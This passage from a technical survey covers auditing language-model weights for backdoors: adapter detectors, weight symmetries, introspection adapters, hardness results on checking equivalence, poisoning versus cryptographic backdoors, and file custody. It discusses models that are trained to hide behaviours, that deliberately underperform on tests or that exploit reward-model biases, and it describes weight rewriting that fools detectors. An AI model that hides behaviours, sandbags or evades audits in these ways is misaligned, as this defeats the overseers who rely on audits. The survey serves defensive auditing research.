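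Z-PEFT reached an AUC of 0.999 on new adapters from attacks and settings it had seen in training. The table shows the average AUC on unseen attacks against news classifiers.

| Training data | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Single-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other attack | 0.872 | 0.815 | 0.479 |
| The three other attacks | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.468 |

The comparison isn't entirely even. PEFTGuard needs so much memory that it completed less than three passes through the three-attack training data in the 24 hours allowed, while Z-PEFT finished in 31 minutes. Pitzalis and colleagues also describe the single-layer detector as using five features, while its current version uses 20, and PADBench has no key or output updates. Even so, the single-layer detector did little better on attacks it had trained on, with AUCs of 0.41 to 0.64 for three of them. It had perfect results on its own test sets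 but not on PADBench.

Z-PEFT also had larger failures. After training on a wide mix of tasks and attacks, it reached an AUC of only 0.635 on one unseen attack, which makes instruction-following models produce toxic answers when a rare word appears. When the training data included that attack, the AUC was 1. When the training data excluded all adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that assigns different ranks to different matrices, the AUC on those adapters was 0.263, meaning that the detector mostly ranked clean ones as more suspicious than backdoored ones. The detector did better on unseen ranks. When it trained on one attack at all ranks but one, its AUC on the missing rank was at least 0.96. After training on the wider mix, its AUC was 0.887 on the one unseen rank tested.

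Even a good AUC can be too low for screening a public repository. Suppose one adapter in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored adapters while flagging 10% of clean ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged adapters would have a backdoor. Pitzalis and colleagues also set the threshold for their reported accuracies using the number of backdoored test adapters, which assumes that the auditor knows that number.

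### Which symmetries Z-PEFT ignores

Z-PEFT's features depend only on the product BA, so the adapter's own symmetry doesn't affect them, provided that BA includes the fixed scaling factor that LoRA software applies to it. Omitting this factor would distort the eight largest singular values and the norms, but not the entropy and other ratios.

Other symmetries matter when an adapter comes with its own rewritten copy of the base, because both are then in the same new coordinates. Rotating the residual stream turns ΔW_h into ΔW_hOᵀ, which has the same singular values if the auditor has treated the normalisation gains the same way in both versions. Changing a head's value basis by S turns its value update into SΔW_h. The singular values stay the same if S is a rotation, but a general S can change them by stretching some directions and shrinking others. For queries, RoPE allows S only to rotate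 and rescale each pair of coordinates, and only the rescaling can change the singular values.

The sum of the query and value updates is more fragile. Its squared norm is

‖ΔW_Q + ΔW_V‖² = ‖ΔW_Q‖² + ‖ΔW_V‖² + 2⟨ΔW_Q, ΔW_V⟩,

and the last term depends on how the query coordinates line up with the value coordinates. Nothing in the model connects the two. Flipping the signs of a head's value coordinates, and of the matching columns of the output matrix, preserves the function but reverses the sign of this term. Even the harmless conversion of Llama files changes the sum, because it reorders the query rows within each head and leaves the value rows alone.

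Z-PEFT also lists the heads in a fixed order and gives each its own coefficients, so swapping two heads can change the score. Averaging the features over heads would prevent this but would also remove the detail that the developers wanted to keep.

| Rewriting of base and adapter together | Query and value spectra | Spectrum of their sum |
|---|---|---|
| Change the factors B and A but not BA | Unchanged | Unchanged |
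| Rotate the residual stream | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Rotate one head's value basis | Unchanged | Changed |
| Stretch one head's value basis | Changed | Changed |
| Swap two heads | Moved to other inputs | Moved to other inputs |
| Rewrite an MLP | Unchanged | Unchanged |

None of this protects the features if the supplier merges the adapter and rewrites only the suspect model's weights. ΔW then includes the changes from the rewriting, and its singular values mostly reflect those changes. Singular values also leave out directions, so Z-PEFT can recognise the pattern typical of a backdoor update but not what the backdoor does.

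### Networks built around the symmetries

A detector can also learn to ignore symmetries from examples. Its developers add randomly rewritten copies of each training model and give every copy the same label. But a layer with just 20 hidden units has 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so the training data can include only a tiny fraction of them.

The alternative is a network whose structure makes its answer independent of the order. One TrojAI team derived such networks from polynomials. A general quadratic formula in N numbers has N² + N + 1 coefficients if it counts xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ separately. If the result must be the same in every order, only four remain:

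a + b Σxᵢ + c Σxᵢ² + d(Σxᵢ)².

The same reasoning, applied to the rows and columns of a weight matrix, leads to sums of products of its entries. The team built a detector that alternates these sums with ordinary layers. On small networks that detect malware in PDF files, it reached an AUC of 0.80 from the raw weights, compared with 0.67 for an order-independent network that used histograms of weights and eigenvalues. But processing even ten 1,000 × 1,000 matrices took more memory than a 24 GB graphics card has.

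These detectors rarely ranked first. Reese and colleagues suggest that histograms may lose too much information and the team may have assumed too much symmetry. The team's networks also did not account for the order of the layers, even though swapping two layers normally changes a model's function.

Wolanowsky and colleagues designed a network that takes the weights of a complete transformer as input. It represents the transformer as a graph, with units as nodes and weights as labels on the edges between them. Each node repeatedly adds up messages from its neighbours, so the numbering of the nodes has no effect. Extra edges connect nodes that must be permuted together, such as the copies of one residual coordinate in different layers.

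One version, GMT-P, has one edge per weight, and only reorderings leave it unchanged. The other, GMT-GL, has the query-key and value-output products on its edges, so any change of basis inside a head also leaves it unchanged. Wolanowsky and colleagues prove that two models give the same GMT-GL graph exactly when the symmetries in their list can turn one model into the other, as long as each head's matrices have full rank.

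They tested both on 4,000 language models with 3 to 5 million parameters, all trained on Shakespeare. Half of the models were then fine-tuned on Wikipedia using LoRA, which changed a random selection of their matrices. The first task was to detect whether a model had been fine-tuned, and the second was to identify which of its weights had changed. The table gives the AUC for the first task and the macro-F1 for the second. Macro-F1 is an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that counts changed and unchanged weights equally.

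| Detector | Fine-tuned or not | Which weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.624 | 0.431 |
| Ordinary network with augmented training data | 0.589 | 0.526 |
| Earlier graph network | 0.936 | 0.904 |
| GMT-P | 0.950 | 0.952 |
| GMT-GL | 0.956 | Not applicable |

Building the symmetries into the detector worked far better than having it learn them from augmented data. But most of the gain came from simply using a graph, and handling every change of basis added only 0.006 to the AUC. GMT-GL can't do the second task because its edges hold products of weights instead of single weights.

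These results fall far short of an audit of a current language model. The test models were tiny and had no backdoors. In a model of Mistral's size, a head's query-key product has 16 times as many entries as the two matrices it replaces. With RoPE, the product also leaves out information, because two heads with the same W_KᵀW_Q can give different scores to tokens some distance apart. Neither version covers rescaling or general rotations of the residual stream, so an auditor would first have to put the weights into a canonical form.

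### Adapters that make a model describe itself

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, use the audited model itself as the detector. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or making mistakes only when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes any of these models describe its own behaviour. A further round of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

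The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and not to confess them. With the introspection adapter attached, 50 of the models described their hidden behaviour correctly at least some of the time. An AI agent investigating the models succeeded in 59% of cases with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. For seven of them, a program that condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses identified the failure to refuse at least once, although the answers never mentioned a cipher. The results were less clear for a model trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers. With the adapter, the model's answers revealed 16 of 52 specific habits, compared with two without the adapter, but never its overall aim.

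The adapter also describes behaviours that the model doesn't have, often ones from the adapter's training set, especially when it is attached to the original base model. For two models that deliberately underperform on tests, 33% of its answers mentioned something like deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of its answers for AuditBench models that don't do this. An auditor should therefore treat a description as a lead to test on the suspect model without the adapter.

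Training such an adapter takes many fine-tuned models, and it can memorise them. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, create more training examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tunes,

λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂,

with a random λ between 0 and 1. The averaged model tends to show both behaviours to some degree, and its target description combines the two. Shuffled copies would give the detector new versions of functions it has already seen, whereas averaging gives it new functions. It works because all the fine-tunes share the coordinates of one base.

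On the Qwen3-14B version of AuditBench, averaging raised the share of correct self-descriptions by 4.7 percentage points, to about 20%. The gain was only 0.4 points in the hardest of the four groups of models. In a separate test on ordinary language tasks, adding random noise to the weight differences had little effect, and randomly scaling them helped less than averaging.

Boëlle and colleagues write that their approach naturally respects permutations because it keeps the model's structure. This is true if someone reorders the suspect model and the introspection adapter together, but an auditor attaches a fixed adapter to whatever model they receive. *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (Merrill and Medley, 2026) reports that behaviour-preserving rewriting cut one such adapter's detection rate from 100% to between 0% and 20% on seven published fine-tunes. An auditor who has the base model should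 therefore match the suspect model to it before attaching the adapter.

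## What inspecting weights cannot establish

Matching can undo a shuffle, rescaling or rotation, but weight inspection would have other limits even if every supplier kept the base model's coordinates. The most basic is that nobody has a fast way to check whether two arbitrary networks compute the same function.

### How hard it is to compare two functions

Since a failed search for symmetries doesn't prove that two models differ, the auditor would need a test that covers every possible input. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows how hard this is for ReLU networks whose weights are exact fractions and whose inputs can be any real numbers. For networks with one hidden layer, equivalence can be decided in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the networks'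 size. For any fixed number of hidden layers greater than one, the problem is coNP-complete. This means that if two networks differ, a short and easily checked proof of it exists, but a fast method for confirming that they never differ would also solve many other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Take the puzzle "x₁ is false, and at least one of x₁ and x₂ is true", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The corresponding network computes

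ReLU(1/3 + T(x₁, x₂) − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)),

where T is zero if each input is 0 or 1 and negative everywhere else. Each inner ReLU is a penalty for breaking one of the two conditions. At the solution (0, 1), both penalties are zero and the output is 1/3. At the other three combinations of 0 and 1, one penalty is 1 and the output is 0. A puzzle without a solution gives a network that outputs 0 on every input, so anyone who can tell whether the network always outputs 0 can tell whether the puzzle has a solution. A puzzle with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations to rule out.

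Having few inputs helps only a little. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves, under a standard assumption about how long logic puzzles take to solve, that the running time must grow like the network's size raised to a power roughly proportional to the number of inputs. Weaker forms of equality are also hard to prove. Proving that two ReLU networks' outputs never differ by more than a chosen ε is coNP-complete, according to *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021). *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) shows that proving two classifiers always choose the same class is also coNP-complete.

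Gegenfurtner and colleagues' efficient test for three-layer networks works only if the first hidden layer is no wider than the input and the weights contain no exact coincidences. They point out that the problem becomes coNP-hard if either condition fails. The hidden layer of a transformer's MLP is several times wider than its input, so the test wouldn't apply even if transformers had no attention.

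Attention makes the problem harder still, because a transformer accepts inputs of many lengths. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that deciding whether two transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, even for a simplified kind in which each token attends only to the highest-scoring token. Any general algorithm therefore needs memory that grows exponentially with the transformer's size. A fairly small transformer of this kind can count to 2^(2^N), a 309-digit number when N = 10, and the shortest input on which it differs from a transformer that rejects everything can be comparably long.

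*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every softmax transformer, whether the model accepts at least one input, even if the model has only two layers. The proof converts a polynomial equation into a transformer that accepts some input exactly when the equation has a whole-number solution, and no algorithm can decide whether such a solution exists for all equations. The result depends on allowing inputs of unlimited length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) shows that an algorithm can solve the problem for inputs up to a given length, or for a class of transformers with fixed-precision arithmetic, though it may take exponential time.

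An auditor cannot try every prompt in practice, although real language models' limited precision and context make it possible in principle. With the 32,768 tokens in Mistral-7B-v0.3's vocabulary, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ prompts of 20 tokens.

### Why a close fine-tune can be an easier case

These results describe the worst case, and a particular pair of models may be much easier to compare. Suppose a unit computes 3x in the base model and 3.01x in the suspect model, with x between −1 and 1. Bounding each output separately gives ranges of −3 to 3 and −3.01 to 3.01, which would allow a difference of up to 6.01. Subtracting first gives 0.01x, so the difference can't exceed 0.01.

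Differential verification applies this idea to whole networks. If a layer receives the vector a in the base and a′ in the suspect, its outputs differ by

(W + ΔW)a′ − Wa = W(a′ − a) + ΔW·a′.

Both networks receive the same input, so a′ − a is zero at the first layer. The verifier then bounds the difference layer by layer, and the bound stays tight as long as ΔW is small and the activations in earlier layers are nearly equal. A ReLU can't enlarge the difference, but the verifier has to approximate the ReLU's effect, which loosens the bound a little each time.

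Teuber and colleagues built a verifier of this kind, VeryDiff, and tested it on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits and particle physics. They made the second network of each pair by pruning the first, sometimes with further training. On the digit networks, VeryDiff proved that a pair's outputs stay close in 352 cases, compared with 175 for the next best verifier. These proofs cover only small regions around particular images.

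Reasoning about differences slowed down proofs that two networks always choose the same class. It did help prove a weaker claim, that the networks agree whenever the original is sufficiently confident. VeryDiff proved this in 77 cases on the particle-physics networks, compared with 18 for a general verifier. Teuber and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink as weight differences grow, so an auditor would have to match shuffled networks first. The test networks are also tiny compared with a language model and have no attention layers.

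### Undetectable backdoors and the case of poisoned data

Cryptographic proofs show that, under stated hardness assumptions, no efficient inspection of the weights can distinguish certain backdoored models from honest ones, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) note in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Khilar points out that these proofs assume the adversary constructs the weights. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who poisons the training data instead can't get the same protection against detection.

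An attacker has a secret rule that decides which prompts are triggers. To install it by poisoning, the attacker labels examples according to the rule and trains the model on them. If the backdoor then responds correctly to new prompts, the model must have learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could train a model the same way to recognise triggers just as well. So an attacker can't use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

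Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using prompts that contained lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on the number at one secret position, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples but had not learned a rule that worked on new ones. The defender and the attacker also had nearly the same accuracy on three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers.

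This covers reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a model has one. An auditor who has never seen the backdoor respond has no triggered examples to learn from. Kaneko therefore tried generating them with trigger inversion, on backdoors that respond only when every string in a set appears. With one or two strings, the generated examples worked as well as correctly labelled ones. With three to eight, the auditor needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs did not succeed within the 10,000 examples allowed.

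The auditor also has to know that the backdoor came from poisoned data. The checkpoint doesn't record this, and a supplier who edited the weights directly could describe the model as an ordinary fine-tune.

### When a defender can succeed

Some backdoors are undetectable in the model as a whole, so *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender the easier task of judging one input at a time. The paper defines this task as a game. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no function f from some class. A trigger is then drawn at random from the distribution. The attacker replaces f with another function from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or the altered function with its trigger, and has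 to tell which.

The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the original and altered functions play symmetrical roles, and the defender could then do no better than guess.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the highest achievable chance of success is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender predicts the answer on the given input from the function's answers on about m random inputs, and flags the input if the function's actual answer is different. The prediction method fails with probability at most d/m. The sample includes an altered input with probability at most mε. With d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁹, choosing m = 1,000,000 keeps both risks at 0.1%. Repeating the prediction on fresh samples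 and taking a majority vote reduces the risk from altered samples further.

Rare triggers therefore make this defence easier, although they are harder to find by ordinary testing. But d, the VC dimension, grows with a neural network's number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, when computing time is limited, a defender can protect any class of functions that is efficiently learnable, and some classes that aren't. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defence takes no longer than evaluating the tree once. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all functions that circuits of moderate size can compute. Kaneko notes that this barrier doesn't arise for poisoning, because a poisoning attacker can't choose the altered function directly.

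A defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of x, and the model f is right on nearly all inputs. The defender can pick a random r and compute f(x + r) − f(r) instead of f(x). Both queries look random, so a backdoor that affects few inputs will rarely change either answer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results of this kind under assumptions about the correct answers, using methods that don't need the weights. The correct answers to ordinary prompts have no known structure this simple, so the method doesn't transfer directly to language models.

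### What a fine-tune learned and whether it is harmful

Even an auditor who could read a weight difference perfectly would still have to judge whether the behaviour it produces is harmful. A developer might legitimately train a model to switch to French whenever a certain tag appears, and that tag works in the same way as a backdoor trigger. Whether a behaviour is harmful can also depend on who uses the model, since a poison-control centre needs frank answers about lethal doses that a homework assistant shouldn't give.

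Finding a real trigger doesn't prove that someone sabotaged the model. Reese and colleagues describe "natural Trojans", weaknesses that a model picks up by learning a false shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit the shortcut even though nobody planted it.

Weight statistics can flag an adapter as unusual, but the auditor needs behavioural tests to find out what the model responds to, as *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* argues. Fine-tuning a model on one trigger phrase probably makes close variants work too, so Khilar claims to recover only a "trigger-equivalent token", which may not be exactly what the attacker chose.

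### Custody of the weights

An auditor can keep track of the files to learn some of what can't be learned from the weights. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from every byte of a file. In practice, two files with the same hash are identical, while changing a single bit gives a completely different hash. Unlike an invariant, a hash changes under every rewriting, including swapping two hidden units or saving the same weights in another format. A matching hash is therefore stronger evidence than any weight comparison, but an auditor can't tell from a mismatch whether the function changed.

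The hash has to come from a source the auditor trusts, not from whoever supplied the file. It should also cover the tokeniser, the configuration and the code that runs the model, because these affect the output too, as the rotary-pairing bug in llama.cpp showed. Separate hashes for each matrix immediately show which ones fine-tuning left unchanged.

A hash can establish that the auditor has the developer's original base model, but not that the base is safe. If the base already contains a backdoor and fine-tuning doesn't change it, the backdoor won't appear in ΔW, the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights. The auditor also needs a reason to trust the clean fine-tunes that methods such as Khilar's rely on.

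An auditor who receives an adapter instead of a merged checkpoint can hash the base model and the adapter separately. This removes most doubts about coordinates, but it doesn't establish what the adapter does.

Custody also matters after the auditor has calibrated a tool, because activation monitors, trained detectors and introspection adapters can all fail if someone later rewrites the model. The auditor can record the model's hash at calibration and check it before each use. The company that deploys the model should make the same check, since an audit of one file doesn't cover a different file on the server. Shuffling a model's weights changes its hash, so a company that shuffles its downloads to destroy hidden malware should keep the original file, or the list of reorderings, to match the shuffled file to the original.

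Reese and colleagues recommend combining provenance checks with careful data sourcing, runtime filtering and monitoring. They consider it impractical for any one organisation to vet all the public data and pretrained models it relies on. Custody records can show who supplied a file and that nobody has altered it since, but a dishonest supplier can still deliver a backdoored model with a valid hash.

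### A worked audit statement

Suppose a company wants to use a customer-service model that its supplier describes as a fine-tune of Mistral-7B-v0.3 and delivers as a merged checkpoint. In 27 of the 32 layers, the weights are close to the base's, but in the other five, the MLP weights have a cosine similarity near 0 with the base's. An auditor matches the hidden units in those five layers to the base's, reorders them, and confirms that the model's logits stay the same up to rounding. The remaining weight difference is 0.8% of the base's norm. The strongest directions in that difference decode into words about refunds and, in one layer, words about refusals.

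The auditor then compares the singular values of the value-output products. In one head, the largest has risen from 5.0 to 5.3, far more than rounding can explain. By Weyl's inequality, no rotation of the residual stream or change of head basis can bring the largest singular value of the difference between the two products below 0.3. This holds even if the matching is wrong, provided that the auditor has paired the correct heads and folded in the gains.

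Finally, the auditor runs the suspect model on 3,000 randomly chosen customer messages and finds no harmful answers. Because of the refusal words, the auditor also sends both models 200 requests for other customers' personal details, and the models refuse equally often.

| Evidence | What the auditor may claim | What remains unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| The base's hash matches the one its developer published | The comparison used the developer's original base | The base has no backdoor |
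| Matching restores the five MLPs | The models share an origin, and someone reordered units without changing the function | The supplier meant to hide something |
| A singular value moved by 0.3 | The rewritings considered can't explain the whole difference | The change is harmful, or the other heads are unchanged |
| The remaining ΔW is 0.8% of the norm | The weights moved little in the base's coordinates | The behaviour changed little |
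| Strong directions decode into refund and refusal words | Fine-tuning changed weights related to these topics | These directions cause a particular behaviour |
| No harmful answers to 3,000 messages | With 95% confidence, fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such messages get a harmful answer | No trigger exists |
| Equal refusals on 200 privacy requests | The tests found no loss of refusals on these requests | The model refuses whenever it should |

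The company would probably like the auditor to write that the model has no backdoor. None of the evidence supports that, and adding a trained weight detector wouldn't change this, especially since TrojAI found that such detectors get worse on large models. The auditor could write instead:

> The delivered file shares its origin with the published Mistral-7B-v0.3. Five of its MLPs had reordered hidden units, which did not affect its outputs. After we restored their order, the largest remaining changes related to refunds and refusals. We found no harmful answers in 3,000 customer messages and no loss of refusals in 200 privacy requests. We cannot rule out behaviour that is too rare for our tests to detect or that depends on a trigger we did not try. These findings apply only to the file with the recorded hash.

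If the supplier later sends a file with a different hash, that file needs its own audit unless the auditor can show that the new weights are an exact rewriting of the old ones.
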